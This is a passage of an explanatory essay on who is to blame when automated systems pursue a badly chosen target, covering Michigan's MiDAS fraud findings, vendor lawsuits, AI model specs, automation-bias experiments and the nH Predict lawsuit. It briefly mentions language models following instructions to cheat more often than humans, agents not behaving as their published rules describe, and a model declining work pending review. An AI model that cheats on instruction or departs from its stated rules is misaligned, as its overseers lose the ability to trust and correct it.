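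In December 2020, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described MiDAS's rules in his *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*. The system looked for discrepancies between the wages employers had paid and the benefits people had claimed. When it found one, it sent the person a questionnaire, due in 10 days if they had chosen electronic messages or 14 days if they used the post. If the person missed the deadline, the system classified them as having intentionally misled the agency.

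People who replied could also end up with a fraud finding. Some of the multiple-choice answers led to one automatically, even if the person had indicated that they did not mean to give false information. MiDAS issued findings of intentional deception but had no way to determine what anyone had intended.

The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the person did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, who later sued, had stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. In May 2014, after an examiner opened a fraud case, the questionnaire appeared in her online account. She did not reply, and she admitted that she sometimes deleted the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. A year later the agency demanded $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380.

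In 2016 the state began reviewing these findings. In the first stage, reviewers found that 93 percent of 22,427 findings by the computer alone were wrong, according to the Associated Press (2017). This is the usual figure for the error rate. The complete review covered people who had received a penalty and had not appealed. SBAM, a Michigan small-business association, published the breakdown.

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
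|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer flagged the case and staff took part | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

Staff used the same decision rules as the computer, which helps explain why so many of their findings were also wrong. The test for a frame error is to imagine a clerk in the system's place, and a clerk would still have falsely accused thousands of people. The difference between 85 and 44 percent may mean that staff used some discretion, but they may also have handled different cases. A reversed finding does not prove that the person was owed the money. One plaintiff accepted that she had reported her wages wrongly but said it was a mistake.

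The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015, according to the State of Michigan (2017). WKAR (2017) reported that the state would refund $20.8 million and had dropped criminal charges against 186 people. By then, according to Carr, some people had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

The class action *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* sought compensation from the state for this wider damage. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the class to people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after March 9, 2015, and in 2022 it allowed them to seek monetary damages (State of Michigan, 2022). The state agreed to settle for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The class had about 3,000 members, so the settlement averages roughly $6,700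 each before any legal fees.

### What became of the claims against the vendors

Cahoo and four others sued three contractors and 19 members of the agency's staff in a separate federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS*. The courts gradually narrowed the case to a single claim, that the defendants had taken people's property without due process. Two contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, were still defending it in 2020.

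FAST, the software company, agreed in 2011 to configure "almost all aspects of" MiDAS and to train the agency's staff. The agency supplied the decision rules and FAST coded them, so the builder configured a target its client had set. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's employees had also helped write the questionnaires.

CSG, a consulting firm, had more influence over the frame than the software's developers did. It helped the agency write its request for bids, which required a system that could decide every type of issue without staff and send out decisions when people had not replied. CSG also advised the agency to spread a person's earnings evenly over time when neither the employer nor the person supplied credible figures, the same method that made Robodebt's debts wrong. It urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

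CSG also gave advice that would have protected claimants. It suggested a questionnaire making clear that the person was suspected of fraud and how much they might owe, and it wanted an examiner to review the computer's recommendations. The agency adopted CSG's advice on spreading earnings but not these suggestions.

Both companies argued that the agency alone had caused the harm. In March 2021, Judge Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled in his *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* that the claims against them could go to trial. He asked whether the harm would have happened without each company's work, and whether the company could have foreseen what the agency would do with that work. The agency had hired CSG for its expertise, so CSG could have foreseen that the agency would take its advice. Lawson found FAST's argument more convincing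 than CSG's because FAST may have had very little control over the agency's policies, but he left the question for a jury.

FAST also argued that it had followed the agency's directions in good faith. Lawson rejected this as a defence because Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, and because FAST had agreed to share some of the responsibility for making the system lawful. He also quoted "MiDAS did not create itself," an appeal court's answer to an earlier attempt to blame the software.

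These rulings did not find either company liable. At that stage a judge must read disputed evidence in favour of the plaintiffs, and a jury might have disagreed with them. In June 2023, the Sixth Circuit appeal court ruled in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) that two agency supervisors were immune, because it was not clearly established in law that the forms and appeal procedures were inadequate for these particular plaintiffs. The court noted that the claims against two of the private companies were still pending.

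No court decided those claims. The four remaining plaintiffs settled for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Lawyers for both companies said their clients would clearly have won at trial, and FAST's side said the plaintiffs had conceded that FAST was not responsible for any of the harm.

The settlements are a poor guide to how much blame each party deserved. The state paid far more in total, but the vendor case averaged $45,000 a person, several times the average in *Bauserman*. The vendor case's total was small mainly because the judge had refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone else the system had accused. That case concerned constitutional rights and a public agency, so it does not determine what a vendor owes under product liability law, or under discrimination law as in *Mobley v. Workday*.

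Evidence about what each company did is more useful than knowing which one built the software. CSG recommended part of the decision frame but wrote none of the code, while FAST coded rules that the agency had supplied. Looking only for the builder would have led to FAST and might have missed CSG, which had more influence over the policy.

### What a builder can do that its clients cannot

A builder can correct a shared flaw for every client at once. In the earlier example, five housing offices with the same set-up made 2,375 wrong closures a year. If each office had to find the problem alone, some might take years, but the builder could change the standard menu in a single update. The makers of the health algorithm could likewise have changed its target once for every hospital that used it.

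The builder can also see patterns that a single client can't. Suppose 15 percent of repaints over damp normally fail within a year. An office that orders 20 of them expects three failures but gets six. That is worrying, but luck alone would produce six or more failures about one year in fifteen, so the head of housing might reasonably wait for another year's figures. A builder with 50 such clients would expect 150 failures in 1,000 repaints but see 300, a difference that luck could practically never explain.

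For general models, the builder also decides in training how a model responds to a doubtful instruction. A client can write "tell us if this target seems wrong" in its instructions, but it can't retrain a model that doesn't follow them. Clients can't easily tell in advance which models will follow such an instruction, so it's harder to put all the responsibility on them for the model they chose.

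These are good reasons to expect more from builders than a working product, but they depend on access to information. A builder that sells software for clients to run on their own computers may never see a repair record. Clients may also have good privacy reasons for keeping records from it. In those cases the builder can still test its menu before selling it, but it can't be expected to notice the 300 failures.

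### Why the builder should not simply overrule its client

Builders often can't tell a bad target from an unusual purpose. An office might order quick repaints because it will demolish the building next spring, or because surveyors already visit every flat each autumn. In a list of job codes, both policies look the same as the mistaken one. This argument is strongest for the supplier of a general model and weak for a company that chose the target itself, because that company decided what the product was for.

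Residents can vote out a council that prefers fast repairs to thorough ones, but not a software company. If a vendor served 50 councils and refused to carry out any lawful repair policy it disliked, its own policy would in effect replace theirs. The vendor could also be wrong, and then the single update that lets it correct errors so efficiently would spread its mistake to all 50 cities.

Warnings seem less intrusive, but clients will ignore them if there are too many. The hospital sepsis model, whose alerts were mostly false, shows how easily a warning system can stop being useful. A builder that fears a lawsuit has a reason to warn about everything, since each extra warning takes almost no effort and might help its defence. The client would then receive a long list of possible problems without knowing which one mattered.

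The argument about power is a convincing reason for a builder not to override its client, but it doesn't justify silence. A council that hears about the 300 failures can still choose to repaint. The problem of too many warnings is a reason to send fewer and better ones.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The builders of general models have to settle this question in advance, because their models receive instructions from businesses the builders know little about. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. The framework ranks instructions by authority. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version put OpenAI's rules first (platform), then the instructions of the business that builds on the model (developer), then those of the person using it (user), and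 finally defaults that businesses and users can change (guideline).

Under OpenAI's 2025 versions of the Model Spec, a model that notices a mismatch between a request and the person's broader goals should briefly point it out, then respect the person's decision. The model should not adopt goals of its own, such as enforcing the law or morality. Pointing out the mismatch is a default, so a housing office could generally turn it off. OpenAI wrote when announcing one revision that a section on avoiding harm and abuse was meant to cover every reason for its models to refuse. A badly chosen target for closing repairs would rarely be such a reason.

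Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude relies more on judgment and compares Claude to a conscientious employee. Claude should normally follow a business's instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for it, even an unstated one, but give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. If a course of action seems mistaken, Claude should say so and respect the final decision. It may decline to take part in something it finds seriously unethical, but it should decline openly rather than quietly do worse work. Anthropic also asks it, for now, not to report its clients to outsiders without authorisation.

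When an instruction is lawful but looks mistaken, both companies therefore favour having their models carry it out and voice the concern. The main difference would probably appear in more harmful cases. If a business told Claude to treat every unanswered letter as proof of fraud, Claude would have a stronger reason to refuse because the instruction would likely harm people outside the conversation.

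The repair office's figures give a rough idea of what each response would achieve. Suppose again that its rule handles 500 of 10,000 requests wrongly. The model detects 300 of these but mistakenly objects to 95 of the 9,500 that the rule handles well.

| What the model does when it has a doubt | Unsuitable jobs it books | Suitable jobs it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | 500 | 0 |
| Complies and voices the concern | 350 | 0 |
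| Declines until a person decides | 200 | 95 |

The middle row assumes that staff act on half of the correct objections and none of the mistaken ones. The last row assumes that whoever takes over always chooses correctly. With these numbers, declining looks attractive if the delay is a day, but much less so if a tenant with a broken front door has to wait a week. A model that made more mistaken objections would also delay more suitable jobs. Voicing a concern is a safer default when a model is often wrong, but it only helps if someone reads the notes.

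Blame also depends on whether the model flags concerns. If it complies without flagging any, the head of housing can plausibly claim not to have known about the problem. That claim is no longer plausible after 300 notes about damp, even if the office ignored them all.

The published rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, but tests of Claude agents in teams showed that the models do not always behave that way. The client also usually decides whether there is a comment field for objections and who reads it. If a builder trains its model to raise concerns and the client removes the only place to raise them, the client is mainly to blame for the model's silence.

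### How developers have seen their own responsibility

Early interviews suggest that many developers did not see such questions as their job. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI. All six agreed that it was useful for their organisation to take ethics into account, but they also all said that their development practices did not do so.

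One of the six led development at a small healthcare software company. Strict regulations already settled most of the ethical questions there, and the respondent said the team thought about them "even less" as a result. Leaving these questions to the regulator is reasonable if the regulator has examined the right one. But a regulator that checks how a company handles patient data may never check whether the product predicts the right thing.

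For a larger study, *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers. Many did not think it was their job to address the questions in responsible-AI guidelines, or did not think they had the power or skill to do so. They tended to leave this work to those before or after them in the supply chain, which for the maker of a component often means the customer.

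Both studies are small and predate today's AI agents, so they can't establish how common these attitudes are now. But they show how a frame can go unexamined without anyone acting in bad faith. The engineer assumes the customer has thought about the target, and the customer may assume a product sold to dozens of other institutions must have a sensible target.

### A duty to warn without a power to refuse

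A middle position is that the builder must tell its client about a suspected frame error, but the client decides what to do. This suits a builder that configures a target its client chose, because the builder understands what the target will do in software and the client has the authority to change it. A company that chose the target itself should correct its product. The supplier of a general model can't contact every business about its instructions, so its duty is to train the model to raise well-founded concerns and test whether it does.

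A warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can change the target, which the repairs officer cannot do. The builder could write to the head of housing once a quarter, listing the addresses that have been repainted three or more times and estimating how many would have needed a survey. One such letter is harder to ignore than 395 separate alerts, and it is easier to check because the office can send a surveyor to ten of the addresses.

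A builder will sometimes hesitate to warn a client because the warning might embarrass the official who bought the system or help a competitor win the next contract. A builder that knows of serious harm at other clients should warn anyway. The commercial risk is a weak excuse for silence because clients can't protect themselves from something only the builder knows.

Michigan's experience suggests that warnings alone may do little. CSG recommended that examiners review the computer's decisions, but the agency went ahead without requiring them to. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice went "unheeded". But the agency's director turned off the automatic decisions in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Evidence of bad results may have persuaded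 her when advice about the design had not, although by then the state auditor had published a critical report and the system was getting bad press.

Warning the client is also not enough when the client's instruction is unlawful. In November 2015 the US Department of Labor formally found that Michigan's automatic fraud decisions had violated federal regulations. A builder with good reason to think a rule is unlawful should refuse to code it, and Lawson's ruling suggests that a court may not accept the client's orders as an excuse.

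Lawful frames can do serious damage too, and a client such as the council may ignore every warning about one. The builder can then decline to renew the contract. This doesn't overrule the council, which can still find another supplier. The builder should give it enough notice to find one, because tenants with leaking roofs would suffer if the repair system stopped overnight. Until the contract ends, a builder that has given a clear and specific warning bears much less of the blame than a client that read the warning and carried on.

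## Can the staff member who signs off fairly be blamed?

If neither the builder nor the housing office corrects a bad target, the repairs officer who signs off the daily list of closures is the last person who can stop a wrong closure. The officer's name is on the closure, so an angry tenant will probably blame the officer first. Whether that is fair depends on what the officer could see and do.

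### The case for holding users responsible

An institution that asks a person to sign off a decision wants that person's judgment on it, and the signature would serve no purpose if signing carried no responsibility. An officer who signs forty closures without reading them has not done the job, whatever the software recommended.

Many users also have duties that do not come from their employer. A nurse who reviews a discharge date owes care to the patient, and a lawyer who files a document owes honesty to the court. A manager's target does not cancel these duties. Professions impose them partly to give their members grounds to resist bad instructions.

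Staff sometimes refuse bad instructions. In die-rolling experiments by Köbis and colleagues, human agents refused instructions to cheat far more often than language models did. An institution that excused everyone who followed a bad instruction would give its staff less reason to refuse.

Responsibility may also make people more careful. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier research and reports that people who expect to account for their decisions show less automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's recommendation despite available information that it is wrong. Users with this bias may act on bad advice, such as approving a repaint for a wall with a leak behind it, or miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. Complex tasks and time pressure may make the bias worse. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people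 to ignore good advice after they have seen a tool make mistakes.

### Why a frame error is hard to see from one desk

Suppose the invented housing office has 20 officers who share its 10,000 requests a year at random. Each officer then gets an average of 25 of the 500 requests that the rule handles badly, or about one a fortnight. Each of these requests reaches the officer as a finished job with a contractor's confirmation. If a tenant reports damp three times, the chance that one officer handles all three reports is 1 in 400.

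An officer can catch an output error more easily than a flaw in the decision frame. If the system books a plumber for a broken window, the officer can see the mistake on the screen. A repaint for a mouldy wall looks right because the screen shows the request, the job code and the number of days, but not the cracked gutter causing the mould. The office chose what the screen would show when it decided which facts mattered.

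The office judges its officers by the same target. Suppose an officer handles 500 requests a year in an average of five days each, and identifies the 25 that need a survey. Booking the surveys adds 37 days to each of those 25 requests, which raises the officer's average to 6.85 days. The office's most careful officer then appears 37 percent slower than the others.

The right answer can also be unclear. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that EU oversight rules cover fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and asks whether a reviewer in hiring must accept the builder's interpretation of fairness. Without an agreed correct outcome, it is hard to show that a tool misled a reviewer. The paper concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove automation bias. An employer will therefore struggle to prove that a reviewer was careless, as will a reviewer who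 tries to prove that the tool was to blame.

### The European Commission's hiring and lending experiment

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating. They published the experiment in 2024 as *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

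The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as applicants. To simulate work, the applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To simulate repaying a loan, they received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to give back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left gender and nationality out. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

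The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries to make 12 choices each, every one between two applicants. Of the professionals, 460 chose without AI, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic one. The display showed how each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade. The researchers also warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen did more sums or repaid more money.

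When two applicants' overall grades differed by two points, the professionals chose the one with the better grade only about 55 percent of the time. Choosing at random would give 50 percent, and 55 percent would result if one professional in ten always followed the grades and the other nine chose at random. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair models than the generic ones, but they followed neither very closely.

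Even this weak influence changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women over men with similar characteristics. That preference disappeared when they used a fair model and became a preference for men when they used a generic one. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair models did not reduce bias by nationality. A small influence in one direction can add up over the 5,724 choices people made with the generic models, even if nobody follows the grades every time.

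Gaudeul and colleagues call this behaviour algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals often overrode the grades, partly to suit their own preferences, although most would have earned more by always following the grades. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the Commission's policy unit, EU Policy Lab, reports that the professionals were just as likely to follow either kind of system but leaves out how weakly they followed both. They were fairly independent and still did not prevent the discrimination, but a reader of the summary could conclude that they were obedient.

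The researchers also held interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants. They saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system, and feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent a profession, but their attitude matters because correcting a frame error usually means challenging the guidelines.

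People can also follow a biased system much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked people to screen job applications with simulated AI advice. Participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no AI advice or unbiased advice. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90 percent of the time. The two experiments differ too much in their tasks and participants to explain the gap between their results, so neither gives a general rate at which people follow AI.

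### Screeners who overrode faulty scores

Human review worked better at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. Hotline staff decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's contact with public services. They needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the cases with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home.

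The county later discovered that a technical glitch had fed wrong values into some of the scores. Researchers could then compare the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, but only about 30 percent of the others. Staff seem to have judged well, since after an investigation, more than half of the cases with scores that were too low received services, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

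Staff were less successful with false alarms. They were less likely to investigate cases that the system had marked as mandatory by mistake, but they still investigated 57 percent of them, compared with 66 percent of all cases marked as mandatory.

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past decisions, so they could not test why staff did well. They think it helped that staff heard the call and could look up the original records, which remained correct when the score was wrong. The staff also had time to check the records and had learned to judge calls before the tool existed. It may also have mattered that the tool gave no reasons for its scores. An explanation might have revealed the glitch, but it might also have persuaded staff not to look at the records. Nobody knows whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

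The glitch was an output error, and correct records were enough to reveal it. They would have been much less useful if the county had chosen the wrong thing to predict. The tool estimated the chance that officials would remove a child from home or that someone would call about the child again. Both outcomes depend partly on how officials and neighbours behave, so neither is quite the same as harm to the child. The researchers judged staff against the corrected score and later decisions to provide services, but these comparisons could not show whether the tool was predicting the right thing.

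Users have been worse at correcting actual frame errors. The doctors who received the American health algorithm's scores knew their patients but corrected only about a tenth of the gap. In Michigan, staff using the same rules as the computer helped to make thousands of false fraud findings. These workplaces differ in many ways, but reviewers plausibly do best when they have reliable information that did not come through the tool and that bears on its particular mistake. A housing officer with moisture readings from three months after each repaint would have a fair chance of noticing the problem.

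### When the user takes the blame for the system

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that blaming the operator can protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. An organisation may arrange this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident, because people still expect the nearest human to be in control after automation has taken most of that control away.

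One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and coolant escaped. The control panel showed that the system had sent a command to close the valve, but not whether the valve had closed. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. The repairs officer's screen has a similar defect, because it shows that the contractor has finished painting but not whether the wall is dry.

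Elish chose these cases to illustrate a pattern, so they do not show how often users take unfair blame. The term also applies only to people with little control. A doctor who has the time and authority to reject a recommendation but signs it without reading it is at fault.

Blaming users, even when they deserve it, can also draw attention away from the rules they work under. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023), the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein contrast policies that try to change individual behaviour (the i-frame) with policies that change the rules and institutions people live under (the s-frame). They argue that their field spent years on the first kind, with disappointing results, and drew attention and political support away from the second. One of their examples is the oil company BP, which promoted the idea that people should reduce their own carbon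 footprints. They also cite experiments in which people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a mild nudge towards green energy.

Several published replies objected that the two kinds of policy can support each other, and a few survey experiments cannot show how often one displaces the other. But at the housing office, training could plausibly displace a change to the target. After a complaint, the head of housing could send the officer on a course about automation bias. The office would then have blamed someone and completed a remedy, and it might leave the target in place for years.

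Chater and Loewenstein's argument is about which response does the most good, but blame also depends on what a person deserves. An officer who knew that a child with asthma slept beside the damp wall, and could have sent a surveyor, is at fault for signing off another repaint. This is true even if changing the target would help far more tenants.

### The dispute over nH Predict

A lawsuit against the American health company UnitedHealth Group centers on how much users really decide. The company's insurance arm sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare benefits. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care after hospital stays and uses a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient with past patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility.

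The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. UnitedHealth Group accepted in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that it had stopped covering his care and that someone had appealed on his behalf, but it denied the central allegations.

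Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the days the tool projected. Staff who missed it risked discipline, whatever the patient's doctor advised. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff had almost no room for judgment. If it applied to an average, they could let one patient stay longer only if others left early enough to compensate.

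The lawsuit is also the source of the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90 percent of those appeals succeeded. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with the other 9,980 unchecked. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower. But if these figures are right, staff probably got very little feedback. If 100 staff members had each handled 100 of those denials, most would never have had one reversed.

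UnitedHealth Group replies that people make the decisions. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who work with patients and facilities. They can approve care but cannot deny it, and they refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians called medical directors. According to the company, only these physicians deny coverage, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The company calls the tool a planning aid that helps families and staff prepare for discharge, for example by arranging care at home.

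Even on this account, the tool has some influence, because coordinators use it to help decide when to review a patient's stay. At that review, they either approve more days or refer the case to a physician. An early projected discharge could therefore lead to an earlier review and an earlier chance of denial. The company stresses that coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgment. But if staff also faced a target tied to the projection, they were less free to use that judgment than the company suggests.

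The court has not decided who is right. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue, which concern whether the insurer kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to hand over documents about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also requires the company to produce records from its internal AI review board, but not the tool's source code or data. The plaintiffs should therefore learn more about the pressure on staff than about how the model works.

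The order also cites a Senate investigation that found the insurer's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019. Because the insurer adopted both together, the rise doesn't show which one caused it.

In September 2026 the company told the court that the case still had no certified class, so it did not yet cover other patients. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to request certification and said it expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may move. On 1 September, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026), Elkins let the company add a new defence, extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose other changes.

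The new defence is the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator. It matters because *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that customers overpaid for plans that did not deliver the promised review. A jury could accept that argument without deciding whether any particular coordinator or physician treated a patient wrongly.

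### When blaming the user is fair

The most basic condition for blame is that the staff member knew about the flaw, or had information that would have revealed it to a reasonably careful person. The hotline staff could compare a score with the call and the records, but an officer who has seen one damp wall once usually has no such comparison to make.

Users also need time to use what they know. Potter describes a separate lawsuit in which plaintiffs allege that a system at another insurer, Cigna, let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. A doctor who worked that fast could be blamed for agreeing to sign at that speed, but not for missing a detail in one patient's file.

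A user with knowledge and time still needs the authority to depart from the output, or at least to pause the case for someone else to review. Requiring a supervisor's approval does not remove this authority, as the hotline showed, but it makes each departure more work.

Finally, users need protection from punishment when they depart from the output for good reason. How much protection they need before blame is fair depends on the harm. It is reasonable to expect a nurse to risk a poor appraisal to keep a patient out of immediate danger, but much less reasonable to expect an officer to risk dismissal over a repaint that might fail.

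| User | Knowledge of the flaw | Time to check | Authority to depart from the output | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs officer | Rarely sees the same wall twice | Little, with a daily list to sign | Can hold back a closure but cannot change the target | None: surveys worsen the officer's average |
| Hotline staff | Had the call and the original records | Enough to look up records | Yes, with approval for the highest-risk cases | Not reported |
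| Professionals in the Commission's experiment | Researchers warned them about the generic model | No limit reported | Complete | Lost at most a few euros |
| naviHealth coordinators | Worked directly with patients | Not known | Could approve longer stays, according to the company | Risked discipline, according to Potter |

Of these users, the professionals in the experiment come closest to meeting all four conditions, although no applicant lost a real job or loan. The repairs officer fails most of them. If Potter's account of the targets is right, the naviHealth coordinators had knowledge and some authority but little protection, and the managers who set the targets deserve more of the blame than the coordinators do. If the company's account is right, its medical directors decided each denial freely and should answer for the ones that were wrong.

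These conditions can be met in part, so blame can be partial too. An officer who cannot change the target can still tell a manager that the same flat is on the list for the fourth time, and is partly to blame if they keep quiet. An officer who reports it and gets no answer has usually done as much as anyone could fairly ask. Some of the public servants who objected to Robodebt were in that position. If the officer reported the flat, the manager who read the report and left the target alone is mainly to blame for the fifth repaint.

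## Can a harm be nobody's fault when everyone did their part?

It is easy to blame a manager who reads that the same flat needs a fourth repaint and leaves the target unchanged, but harder to blame anyone when no such report exists and everyone did their job.

Suppose that fifteen years ago a committee at the housing office chose the average number of days to close a repair request as its target. The choice was sensible because most requests then concerned locks, taps and boilers, and tenants had complained about the wait. The committee no longer exists. A new head of housing finds the target in the council's plan and buys an AI system to meet it. The contract asks for a lower average, using the office's own list of jobs, and the system's builder delivers exactly that. The repairs officer follows the manual, which says to sign off each job after checking that the contractor has confirmed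 it. In its first November the system books a repaint for a damp bedroom. By January the mould is back and the tenant's child is in hospital with breathing problems.

Everyone has an excuse, though some excuses are stronger than others. The committee had control but could not have foreseen the software. The builder could foresee that its system would prefer quick jobs, but it knew nothing about the flats. The officer had no power over the target. The head of housing had that power but had not yet received any complaints.

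### Many hands and other barriers

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. The problem is that so many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Part of the difficulty is that outsiders often can't find out who did what. In the damp bedroom case we know who did what, but the question of blame is still open. Thompson argued for judging officials one by one, rather than blaming whoever is in charge or blaming everyone as a group.

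Several people can each be fully to blame for the same harm. If two people push a car off a cliff, each of them is to blame for the loss of the whole car. Each contributor needs an excuse of their own, however many others were involved.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996 and listed it as one of four barriers to accountability. The second is that people treat bugs as a fact of life, so nobody answers for a particular bug. The third is that people blame the computer, and the fourth is that software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for what the products do.

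The software in the damp bedroom case has no bug, but that can also be a barrier to accountability, because the office may conclude that nothing went wrong. The other barriers apply too. The office can tell the tenant that the system chose the repaint, and the builder can keep its rights in the software while pointing out that it fully met the specification.

### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

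A more radical view is that with some machines there is nobody to find, however good the evidence. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its standard form:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives.
2. When a machine works as its manual describes, the operator has this knowledge and control, and accepts responsibility by switching the machine on. When the machine departs from the manual, responsibility goes to the manufacturer.
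3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
4. People often can't supervise such a machine, because it is too fast, knows more than they do, or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society can't do without these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

So machines will increasingly cause harm for which it would be unjust to blame anyone. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making them miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

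The argument depends on the third premise, and the repair system does not satisfy it. The office wrote down the objective and the list of jobs, and anyone who read both could have worked out that the system would choose a three-day repaint over a forty-day survey. The second premise therefore applies and makes the operator, here the housing office, responsible. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is fully responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, responsibility moves to the manufacturer. The repair system fits the first case, because it worked normally and the harm came from how the office used it.

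A defender of the gap could reply that many real systems are much less transparent than this one. Nobody could have predicted the score that the American health algorithm would give a particular patient, but the hospital did not need to predict it to ask whether spending was a good measure of illness. Matthias also argues that being able to predict such machines statistically is not enough, because a good average is no guarantee against a particular error. That is a fair point about freak errors, but a frame error is a pattern across many cases, which statistics are good at predicting.

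Even the lift could be an example of frame error. Suppose it minimises the average wait across the building. If it saves 900 people on busy floors ten seconds each but makes five people on a quiet floor wait an extra twenty minutes, the average improves, because 9,000 seconds are saved and only 6,000 lost. The manufacturer could have known that minimising the average would leave people on quiet floors waiting longer, even though it could not have known that an executive would be among the five.

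Matthias's argument is stronger when applied to a language model that departs from its frame. If the office ran its queue on such a model, and the model one day cancelled a gas repair for no reason anyone could reconstruct, there might be a real gap in responsibility. But a model that faithfully follows its frame is close to the opposite case.

### Is there a gap at all?

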